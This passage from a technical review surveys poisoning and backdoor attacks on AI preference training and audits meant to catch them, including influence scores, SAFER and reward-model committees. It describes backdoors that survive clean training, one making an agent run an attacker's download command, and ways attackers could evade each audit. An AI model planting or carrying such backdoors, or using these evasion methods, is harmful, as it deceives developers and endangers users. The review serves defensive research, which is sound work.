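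Zeng and colleagues state that extra safety fine-tuning and RLHF have proved ineffective against such backdoors, and cite three earlier studies. Two of those planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. The third, by Rando and Tramèr, measured whether poisoned training creates a backdoor, not whether later clean training removes it. The citations therefore don't establish whether further training removes backdoors planted during preference training.

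The most recent measurements concern backdoors planted even earlier, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program.

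The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences from HH-RLHF, and GRPO on command-line tasks. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| After clean training with | Trigger that occurs in ordinary text | Rare string as trigger |
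|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Then DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Then GRPO | 92.7% | 10.5% |

DPO had almost no effect on either backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor visible. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining would have seen little sign of it, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which it would receive commands.

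The 92.7% success rate counts the best of 32 attempts, so it makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one attempt. But it still means that single attempts succeeded at least 8% of the time on average, which is a serious risk for an agent that runs thousands of commands.

The backdoor survived better in larger models. With the ordinary-text trigger, attack success after all three stages was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The largest has only 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in models as large as the leading commercial ones, but these results give no reason to expect those models to be safer.

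Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After all three stages, the poisoned 4B models chose the right command name in 67.2% of command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned model, and wrote the whole command correctly in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. They never produced the harmful command on ordinary command-line requests.

These results show that clean preference training can leave an existing backdoor intact, but they are weaker evidence about backdoors that come from preference data. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, while a preference attack may involve only a few hundred pairs and embed the backdoor less deeply. Their DPO stage also taught the model to give safe answers in conversation, which has little to do with running commands. Clean safety preferences might do more against a backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers.

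The competition models are public and their triggers are known, so a researcher could continue training one of them on clean preference pairs and measure the trigger's effect after each pass. Running BEEAR on the same model with the same amount of computation would show whether imitating the trigger is worth the extra effort.

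## Auditing preference data with influence scores and internal features

Because backdoors are hard to remove from a finished model, a developer may prefer to check the preference pairs before relying on them. Most detectors in the earlier experiments came from image classification and look for unusual pairs. Newer methods are designed for preference data. One estimates how much each pair harms the reward model's performance on a small set of trusted comparisons. Another examines the reward model's internal response to the two answers. Several others compare each label with judgements from other reward models or annotators.

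### Estimating the effect of a single pair

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this idea to reward models. The defender needs a trusted set, which is a small collection of preference pairs whose labels they have good reason to believe. The influence score of a training pair $d_i$ is

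$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i),$$

where:

- $\nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, which gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model's parameters $\theta$.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian of the training loss. It converts that push into an estimate of how far the parameters would move, given the resistance from the rest of the data.
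- $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set, which shows whether the movement would make the model better or worse on the trusted pairs.

A positive score means the pair is harmful, because removing it from a dataset of $n$ pairs would lower the trusted loss by about $\mathcal{I}(d_i)/n$. Wu and colleagues' gradient-based attacks use the same inverse Hessian to find the most useful labels to flip.

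The wine-stain example shows how the score works if we leave out the Hessian. Suppose a trusted pair correctly prefers the salt answer and the model gives that preference a probability of 0.82. A training pair with the same two answers and a reversed label has an influence of $0.18 \times 0.82$, or about +0.15. With the correct label, its influence would be $-0.18 \times 0.18$, or about −0.03.

The score can also be positive when the model has already learned the false label. In the earlier illustration, 20 consistent false labels gave a harmful answer a lead of 3 points, so each had a loss of only 0.05 and a loss filter would miss them. If one trusted pair correctly marks that answer as the loser, each false label has an influence of about $0.95 \times 0.05$, or +0.05. Honest pairs about unrelated subjects would score close to zero. The method therefore has an advantage over removing loss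 outliers, provided that the trusted set contains a relevant comparison.

The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model, so Min and colleagues use an approximation that needs only the gradients of individual pairs. They train only 42 million added parameters instead of the whole model, and compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. For 100,000 pairs, the compression reduces storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients takes 11.1 hours, but calculating the influence scores then takes only 92 seconds. A developer could reuse the compressed gradients with several trusted sets with little extra computation.

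### How well influence scores find faulty labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on two biases that human annotators often have. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped labels by a fixed rule. For length bias, they made every label in a fifth of the dataset favour the longer answer, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour answers that flatter the user or agree with them too readily. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B.

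The trusted set for length bias contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. The set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was less sycophantic.

AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how many unflipped pairs the defender would have to flag to catch 80% of the flips.

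| Detector | AUC: length | AUC: sycophancy | Wrongly flagged: length | Wrongly flagged: sycophancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |
| Distance from the trusted set's average | 0.576 | 0.560 | 72% | 76% |
| Distance from similar trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 | 70% | 77% |

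Ranking pairs by low confidence in the label is the same as ranking them by high loss, so the second row directly tests the ranking that loss outlier removal uses. Influence scores clearly beat that ranking. They also beat GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, used as judges of which answer was more helpful, although the margin over GPT-4o on length bias was only 5.3%.

They are still too inaccurate for automatic deletion. To catch about 790 of the 984 length flips, the developer would also have to delete about 4,700 unflipped pairs. A detector with a respectable AUC can still have a low detection rate when the developer can tolerate few false alarms. The reward-margin detector in *The Alignment Illusion* had an AUC of 0.670 but did no better than random flagging at a threshold that allowed few false alarms.

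Influence scores are useful for deciding which pairs a person should check first. When Min and colleagues applied them to the original HH-RLHF labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

The retraining results are less convincing. The researchers reversed the labels of the most suspicious pairs and trained new reward models. Reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the concise trusted pairs from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs with a longer preferred answer. Accuracy over both groups rose only from about 47% to 49%. Even the model trained on the original labels was only about 49% accurate overall, which is no better than guessing and far below the usual accuracy of roughly 72% on HH-RLHF. This suggests a problem with the training or the measurement, so the detection test should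 be repeated with a normally accurate reward model.

In the sycophancy test, overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, but it improved only on the trusted pairs the researchers had used to choose which labels to reverse. Accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 74% to 68%.

### What the trusted set must contain

Min and colleagues found that a trusted set of 50 pairs was enough to detect the two biases accurately. However, a trusted set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of only 0.620. A general set of validation pairs also did worse than one chosen to expose the particular bias. The defender therefore needs some idea of which bias the false labels introduce.

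Length and sycophancy biases affect the whole dataset, so almost any comparison of a short and a long answer provides some evidence. A trusted set is much less likely to cover an attack on a single answer. If the answer appears in 20 of 30,000 pairs, a trusted set of 50 similar pairs has only about a 3% chance of including it. With 2,629 pairs, the chance is about 83%. Near-copies of the answer would improve these odds, but a small trusted set could easily contain no evidence about the attacker's target.

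The trusted labels also have to be correct. Because a false label has so much more influence than a correct one, one false trusted label in the wine-stain example could cancel four correct ones. Min and colleagues selected their trusted pairs from the dataset's own validation split, by length or by sycophancy scores from language models. This is reasonable for studying bias, but an attacker who can alter a public dataset may be able to alter its validation split too.

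The flips in these tests are between random noise and a real attack. They all push the model in one direction, but nobody selected them for maximum effect or to avoid detection. Min and colleagues did not test RankPoison. The length test resembles it but isn't restricted to close comparisons. That restriction wouldn't necessarily hide the flips from influence scores, because the loss on a falsely labelled close comparison still has a slope of about 0.5.

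### SAFER: looking for safety features

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) needs no trusted pairs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a combination of simpler features. At each point in the text, the autoencoder can use only 64 of its 16,384 features. Because so few are active at once, each feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as insulting language or a refusal to give illegal advice.

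The method works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the preference data. Shi and colleagues used about 102,000 safety-related pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.
2. Train the autoencoder on the reward model's internal activity, first on general text and then on the preference data.
3. For each feature $i$, add up its activity over all the preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and over all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculate
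$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$
where the constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores.
4. Ask GPT-4o to rate how closely the features with the largest positive or negative $s_i$ relate to safety, and keep those with the highest rating. This left 32 features.
5. Give each answer a safety total, which is the activity of the features with positive $s_i$ minus the activity of those with negative $s_i$. Divide it by the answer's length, then subtract the rejected answer's result from the preferred answer's.

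A high final score means the preferred answer looks much safer than the rejected one. In one example, the preferred answer refuses to reveal someone's credit card details and the rejected answer agrees to. A low score means the label favours the answer that looks less safe, so SAFER treats the pair as suspicious.

There is some evidence that these features affect the reward model's decisions. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one safety feature by five, the scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety-related pairs, but only 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs.

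A low score doesn't always mean a bad label, though. In another example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The annotator sensibly preferred an answer about building tension to one that refused to help with poisoning, but a safety feature counted against this choice. Deleting many such pairs could teach a reward model to favour needless refusals.

### SAFER's tests on clean and poisoned data

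Shi and colleagues first used SAFER to clean the data. They deleted the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models based on Llama 3.2, and measured how often these preferred the better answer in the safety section of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Deleting 4% of the pairs raised accuracy from 92.30% to 94.20% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.86% to 96.46% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Deleting random pairs, or pairs flagged by a reward-based method, improved accuracy little or not at all.

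These gains are modest, and chance may explain part of them. The smaller model's accuracy ranged from 91.22% to 92.97% across different rates of random deletion. The paper also gives two figures for the larger model after SAFER deleted 8% of the pairs, 95.95% in one table and 94.83% in another.

The poisoning test had a much larger effect. Shi and colleagues flipped the labels on the pairs with the highest SAFER scores, and compared this with flipping random pairs and flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps. These are the results for the larger model.

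| Pairs to flip chosen by | Safety accuracy, 0.5% flipped | Safety accuracy, 5% flipped | Chat accuracy, 5% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No flips | 94.9% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Random choice | 94.7% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Largest reward gap | 93.2% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Highest SAFER score | 86.9% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

About 500 flips were enough to lower safety accuracy by eight percentage points. At 5%, the SAFER attack did the most damage to safety without lowering chat accuracy, so a general test would not reveal it.

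The test shows that the scores identify labels that matter for safety, but not that SAFER can detect poison. Shi and colleagues used the same scoring method to choose which labels to flip, and did not use SAFER to look for the flipped pairs afterwards. Flipping a label swaps the two answers in the final subtraction, which changes the sign of the pair's score. With features from a clean reward model, the highest-scoring pairs would become some of the lowest-scoring ones, so they would be easy to find. But a real defender would have to take the features from a reward model trained on the poisoned data, and would face an attacker who chose pairs in some other way.

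SAFER may nevertheless help against the attack that defeated the other defences in Wu and colleagues' language-model experiment. The false labels in that attack consistently supported one another, but SAFER also uses the content of each answer. If the promoted answer gives dangerous instructions, SAFER could give low scores to all 20 pairs that prefer it, however well the reward model fits their labels. This depends on the poisoned model still representing the instructions as unsafe, which nobody has tested.

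SAFER doesn't need trusted pairs, but it still relies on GPT-4o to recognise safety features and on most labels in the dataset being honest. GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators for over 80% of a random sample of 500. The labels matter because the sign of $s_i$ determines whether a feature counts as safe, though a small attack is unlikely to reverse that sign for a common feature. A larger limitation is that SAFER covers only safety features, which would not reveal an attack that promotes long answers or Coca Cola.

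### Committees and other filters

A developer can also check each label against other reward models. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean preference data, including one that uses a committee of six publicly available reward models. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

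| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete if the whole committee disagrees | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Delete the lowest average reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
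| Delete if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Deletion by majority vote scored highest on all four datasets. The reward-gap method is a form of loss outlier removal that averages eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. It improved the score slightly on HH-RLHF and almost not at all on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, and it lowered the score on UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li reported its results at the best of four deletion rates.

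On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that the whole committee rejects lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting those that a majority rejects raised it to 8.48. This is strange because the unanimous rule deletes only some of the pairs that the majority rule deletes. Label quality alone can't easily explain the difference, and the scores may vary a great deal between training runs.

These tests concern ordinary labelling mistakes, not deliberate attacks. The committee replaces a trusted set, and it helps only if its members were trained on unpoisoned data. Even a clean committee might accept the injected pairs from Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment, because a clean reward model agreed with many of those labels.

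Relying on consensus among annotators has a similar weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* proposes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the correct labels, and gives more weight to labels with broad agreement. This should help with careless annotators, who make different mistakes, but several fake accounts that always agree with one another could look reliable.

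Shi and colleagues also mention COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, recent methods that use heuristics or ensembles to handle poor preference data. COBRA is the most relevant to poisoning, since the title of its 2025 paper describes a consensus-based reward for mitigating malicious feedback. Shi and colleagues object that these methods depend on overall statistics and may discard unusual but valuable labels. They report no results for the three methods and don't compare SAFER with them, so their experiments provide no evidence for this criticism.

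### Attackers who know about the audit

Neither Min and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested their method against an attacker trying to evade it. Both methods have weaknesses that such an attacker could exploit.

The attacker could try to evade influence scores by choosing a target unrelated to anything in the trusted set. The false labels would then have little effect on the trusted loss and receive scores near zero. An attacker who can write answers could weaken SAFER's signal by surrounding a harmful instruction with harmless text, because SAFER divides each answer's safety total by its length.

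A committee of public reward models is especially easy to prepare for, because the attacker can run the same models. They could look for pairs where most of the committee disagrees with an honest label, and flip those labels. Each false label would then match the committee's majority vote, so the filter would keep it.

A trusted set is much easier to keep secret. Fifty pairs are few enough that a developer can write and label them privately and replace them before the next audit. An attacker who can't see them has to guess which comparisons to avoid.

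## Why a defence works in one experiment and fails in another

The table lists the main tests of defences against poisoned or faulty preference data. A dash means the number of repeat runs is unclear.

| Study | Attack | Model | Poisoning rate | Defence | Effect of the defence | Runs | Did the attacker plan for it? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Label flips to promote or demote one answer | LLaMA-7B reward model | 0.3% | Spectral outlier removal, loss outlier removal, ALIBI | Success stayed near 100% | 1 | No |
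| Wu and colleagues | Label flips to promote or demote one robot clip | Small neural networks | Up to 10% | ALIBI | Helped on Hopper and Walker2D, not on Reacher | 5 | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Label flips to promote or demote one review | Neural network or linear model | 10% | ALIBI | Success fell from 100% to about 60% (promotion) or 40% (demotion) | 5 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Label flips favouring longer answers | LLaMA-7B reward model, then PPO | 5% | High-loss removal | Longer answers to 65% of prompts, down from 73% | – | No |
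| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Backdoor in the pairs with the largest gaps | Mistral 7B, DPO | 5% | Low-loss removal | Caught 60% of the poison | – | No |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Injected pairs about a chosen name | 11-billion-parameter language model, best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% | Clean reward model from separate data | At first, it seldom chose answers with the name | – | No |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Random label flips | GPT-2 Large, DPO | 40% | rDPO | Matched DPO on clean data | – | No attacker |
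| Fu and colleagues | Backdoor that lowers helpfulness | Llama-3-8b | 5% | Training on the top-scoring 10% of pairs | Damage fell from 48 points to 8 | – | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | Backdoor with a fixed trigger | Two Llama 2 7B models, RLHF | 25% | BEEAR | Success fell from over 90% to 0.8% | – | No |
| Dutta and colleagues | Backdoor triggered by angry remarks | Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 10% | BEEAR | Success on new remarks fell from 75.8% to 72.7% | – | No |
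| Min and colleagues | Label flips favouring longer answers | Llama-3-8B reward model | 6.6% | Influence scores | Catching 80% of flips meant flagging 34% of other pairs | – | No |

BEEAR cut attack success by more than 90 percentage points in one of the two experiments covered here and by about three in the other. Each result also depends on the attack, the model and the data, so a list of good and bad defences would be misleading.

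Comparing rows can't show which of these factors mattered most, because any two rows usually differ in several ways. The two BEEAR tests, for example, differed in the model, the training method, the poisoning rate and the kind of trigger. Experiments that change one factor and keep the rest fixed are more informative, but there are few of them, and most measured how well attacks worked without a defence.

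### Differences in the attack, the model and the data

The type of attack has the clearest measured effect on a defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues kept the model, dataset and poisoning rate the same and changed only how the attacker chose the pairs. Low-loss removal caught 60% of the poison with one selection method and missed most of it with the other two. This is probably because a model that has learned the trigger easily fits very clear comparisons, but this explanation is an inference.

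The poisoning rate matters within an experiment. In Wu and colleagues' robot and Atari tests, attackers had more success against the defences when they flipped 10% of the labels than when they flipped fewer. But the rate is a poor guide to which defences will work across experiments, since three failed at 0.3% and BEEAR succeeded at 25%. One reason may be that extra poison doesn't weaken every defence. Extra poison overwhelms ALIBI, whose guarantee weakens with each flipped label. However, spectral outlier removal can work with a smaller distance between clean and poisoned examples when poison is more common, and a trigger in a quarter of the training data probably leaves clearer traces in the model than a rarer one. BEEAR may therefore have benefited from the high rate, but Zeng and colleagues did not repeat its successful test at a lower one.

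Almost all measurements of how the choice of model affects results concern attacks, not defences. The attack needed twice as much poisoning to reach 100% success on the linear Amazon model as on the neural network, and average attack success in PoisonBench ranged from under 1% to over 80% depending on the language model. Hardly anyone has tested one defence on several models, so it is unclear whether a model that is hard to attack is also easy to defend. One exception is Fu and colleagues' filter, which gave similar results on Llama-3-8b and Qwen-1.5-14b.

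The choice of target also has a large effect on attacks, as the gap between Trump and Tesla in PoisonBench shows. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a theoretical reason. A target close to what clean training would produce usually takes fewer label flips, because the attacker has a smaller gradient to cancel. But the dataset must also contain pairs whose flipped labels push the model toward the target, and finding out whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general.

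There is less evidence on how the choice of target affects defences. ALIBI reduced demotion more than promotion on Amazon, but Wu and colleagues always tested the defences on the most extreme outputs. An attacker with a less ambitious target might need fewer flips and get past a defence more easily. Success rates would also have to be interpreted differently, because an average review already matches or beats about half of the others before any attack. A promotion success rate of 60% would therefore be a small change for that review but a very large one for the worst review in the dataset.

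Repetition in the data is the main explanation for the language-model result, but this is an inference, because nobody has rerun the test without the repeated answers. There is better evidence that the data matter in some way, since ALIBI helped on only two of the three robot tasks despite their similar set-ups. Exact repetition can't easily explain that difference, because clips of random movement rarely repeat. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on linear classifiers in which the distribution of the data largely determined how well a model withstood poisoning. They conclude that developers could make a substantial difference by controlling which data they collect.

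### How the test changes the result

How effective a defence appears against the same attack depends on what researchers count as complete success. Weight averaging removed more than half of the effect of new angry remarks when the baseline was models with a different trigger, but only 30% when the baseline was zero. Similarly, the loss filter reduced RankPoison's effect by one-third when measured against a 50% baseline, but by only about a tenth when measured from zero.

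How well a filter appears to work can also depend on whether a study measures the share of poison caught at the filtering stage or the model's behaviour after retraining. Few of these studies report both.

Researchers also choose how much each side knows, and a different choice could reverse a close result. Wu and colleagues gave the loss-based defence the size of the attack budget, and Zeng and colleagues told BEEAR's defender what the backdoor did. The attackers could often see all of the data.

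The choice of attack matters too, because the best attack on an undefended model may not be the best once the developer adds a defence.

### Attacks designed to get past a defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much difference this knowledge can make. They studied linear classifiers, including a spam detector for the Enron email dataset and a classifier that decides whether IMDB film reviews are positive. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

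The defender used five detectors to delete suspicious examples before training. They included detectors based on the distance to nearby examples, on the training loss and on singular-value decomposition, which spectral outlier removal also uses. Earlier attacks, which ignored these detectors, failed. The new attacks raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, despite the detectors. Someone who had tested only the earlier attacks would have concluded that the defences worked.

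The attacks combine two ideas. The first is to treat the detector as a constraint. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq F, \quad |D_p| \le 0.03\,|D_c|, \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poison, $F$ the set of examples that the detector would accept, and $\hat\theta$ the classifier trained on both. The attacker looks for the most harmful examples that still pass the check. An exact solution would take too much computation, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

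The second idea is to place the poisoned examples close together. Each one then has many near neighbours, all of them poisoned, so a detector that looks for isolated examples can miss it. The classifier also shifts to fit the group, which lowers the loss on the poisoned examples.

Rank-by-distance attacks on preference data have a similar effect, though they aren't designed to. Their false labels support one another, which may be why such a simple attack did so well against the defences in the language-model experiment.

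The 2018 figures may not apply directly to reward models. Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers and could add new examples wherever they liked, while an attacker who only flips labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset. Their attacks also had little effect on a third dataset, where the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The loss-based detector became effective again when the attacker guessed wrongly how the defender would train the classifier.

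An attacker who knows the defence may still fail to get past it. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, adaptive attackers couldn't get poisoned images into the sets that Meta-Sift selected. However, those experiments tested image classification, and Meta-Sift kept only a small part of the data.

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which attackers designed their poison around a particular defence for preference learning. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing robust methods for fixed preference datasets protect against random noise or changes in the data distribution, and that protection against deliberate attacks existed mainly for online RLHF, where the model learns while people are still giving feedback. They designed their own DPO methods to handle a limited number of label flips, including adversarial ones. This is closer to the real threat, but attackers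 who study the finished methods could still find a weakness in them.

A basic adaptive attack wouldn't be difficult to try. An attacker using rank-by-distance could run a copy of the developer's filter on the altered data, restore the labels of any flipped pairs it caught, and flip the next-closest pairs instead. If the filter caught 60% of the candidates, the attacker would have to try about 225 pairs to find 90 that survived. The later candidates would resemble the target less and have less effect, so the filter would still make the attack harder, and an adaptive test would measure by how much.

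### Whether to count poisoned pairs or give a percentage

Most of these experiments describe the size of an attack as a percentage of the dataset. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a larger dataset is harder to poison because the attacker must corrupt more examples. If it depends on the number of corrupted examples instead, collecting more data gives no protection and makes those examples easier to hide.

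Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters in pretraining. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that a successfully attacked model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt.

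The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the percentage needed fell more than 20-fold while the number stayed the same. The attack also began to work at about the same point in training, once the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

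The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, and the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

#### Why the result may not carry over to preferences

The kind of clean data added matters here. In the fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues added ordinary instructions. The clean examples most relevant to the backdoor were harmful requests that the model should refuse, and they always included as many of those as poisoned examples. Their result shows that a large amount of unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but not what happens when honest examples directly contradict the poison.

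Additional honest labels weaken a plain label-flipping attack mainly when they concern the answer the attacker targeted. If a harmful answer appears in 20 pairs and the developer collects another 20 honest comparisons of it, an attacker who flipped the first 20 labels no longer has a majority. If the developer instead collects 30,000 comparisons of other answers, the false labels keep most of their effect. The total size of a dataset therefore doesn't show how many honest labels concern the target.

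*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* leads to the same distinction. Its lower bound on the number of flips is proportional to the length of $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target. That loss is a sum over all the pairs, so doubling the dataset with a second batch just like the first roughly doubles both $g^\dagger$ and the bound. But new pairs whose features are unrelated to the change the attacker wants add almost nothing to $g^\dagger$, so the bound barely changes.

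The poisoned examples also differ in how much information they contain. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and a language model learns from predicting each token, whereas a flipped label reverses a single choice between two answers. In RLHF, that label affects the language model only indirectly, by changing the reward model that scores its answers. DPO is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because it trains the language model directly on the preference data, so the 250-document result may apply better to a DPO backdoor than to label flips in a reward model's training data.

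Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. They left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

#### What the preference experiments suggest

The number of flips an attack needs varies across the preference experiments. About 90 were enough to promote one answer in Wu and colleagues' language-model test, but RankPoison failed with about 3,300 and needed nearly 10,000. The percentages are closer, at 0.3% and 3%, but still differ by a factor of ten. The attacks' different goals probably explain much of this gap. Evidence about one answer is concentrated in a few pairs, while evidence about the value of longer answers, which RankPoison promotes, is spread over the whole dataset.

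More generally, the 2022 paper *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* conjectures that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$. The tolerable number would then grow with the dataset, and the tolerable percentage would be lower for tasks that take more clean examples to learn.

Suppose a reward model needs 10 honest comparisons of an answer to score it correctly. If the answer appears in 20 of 30,000 pairs, the model needs about 15,000 pairs to get those 10 comparisons, so $N/n$ is only 2. A general lesson learnable from any 100 pairs would have an $N/n$ of 300 in the same dataset. These inputs are invented and the conjecture leaves out a constant factor, but the example shows how a dataset can be much less robust for one target than for another.

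The paper connects the conjecture to Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence in which the developer divides the data into separate subsets, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each flipped label can therefore affect only one vote. To guarantee a majority against 90 flips, the developer would need at least 181 models, each trained on about 166 of the 30,000 pairs. Reward models trained on so few pairs would probably be poor. With 300,000 pairs, each model could train on about 1,660, making the same 90 flips easier to tolerate.

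Whether the share or the number of poisoned labels is the more useful measure also depends on how the attacker gets access. Four dishonest annotators in a team of 70 control nearly 6% of the labels however large the dataset becomes, provided that everyone labels an equal share. An attacker who pays for each fake account or bribed label can buy only a limited number. A larger dataset then helps the defender only if it contains more honest evidence about the target.

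Nobody seems to have tested this directly on preference data. A researcher could keep the same 90 flips and enlarge the dataset once with new comparisons of the target answer and once with unrelated pairs. If attack success fell only in the first case, neither the total number of pairs nor the percentage poisoned would be a good measure by itself.

### How strong the tested attackers were

Many attackers in these experiments had advantages that an ordinary annotator would lack. Wu and colleagues' attacker could search the whole dataset for the most useful labels. RankPoison needed a clean reward model to find close comparisons, and the strongest DPO backdoor worked best when the attacker knew which language model the developer would train. Nika and colleagues' theoretical work assumes an attacker who can write pairs with any features.

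A defence that fails against such an attacker might stop a weaker one. Suppose an annotator labels only one of the 20 pairs that contain a harmful answer, and flips that label. The other 19 labels are honest, so a model that fits all 20 as well as possible gives the false label a probability of 1 in 20. The false label's loss is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for each honest label. Loss outlier removal had almost no chance of deleting the false labels when all 20 were false, but it has a fair chance of deleting this one. Some unusual honest labels elsewhere in the data may still have higher losses.

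ALIBI should also do better here, because its guarantee is strongest for a single flip. rDPO succeeded against random flips, and random flips barely affected the undefended robot reward models. A developer mainly worried about careless work or one disgruntled annotator may therefore get more protection from these defences than the language-model result suggests.

This argument has limits. When Wu and colleagues restricted the attacker to part of the robot and Atari data, attack success fell only slowly. They ran those tests without a defence, so it is unclear how the defences would have performed against the restricted attacker.

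Full access to the data is also realistic in some cases. Anyone can download a public preference dataset, choose the best labels to flip and publish the altered copy under a new name. The attacker could test the copy against well-known defences first, which none of the attackers in the table did.

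## Using these defences when training a reward model

An unreliable defence can still be useful if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Filtering discards some honest data, and collecting several votes on each pair costs money. The protection either one provides depends on the attack and on how much honest annotators disagree.

### What a filter removes

Suppose 90 of the 30,000 preference pairs in a dataset are poisoned. That share, 0.3%, was enough for the attack to succeed completely in Wu and colleagues' language-model experiment. Suppose also that the developer's detector catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, which would be better than any detector measured on preference data so far. Deleting every flagged pair would remove 81 poisoned pairs and about 1,500 clean ones, or about 18 clean pairs for each poisoned one, and would leave 9 poisoned pairs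 in the data.

| Detector | Poisoned pairs in 30,000 | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned pairs left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 81 | About 1,500 | 9 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,500 | 1,350 | About 1,425 | 150 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 34% | 90 | 72 | About 10,200 | 18 |

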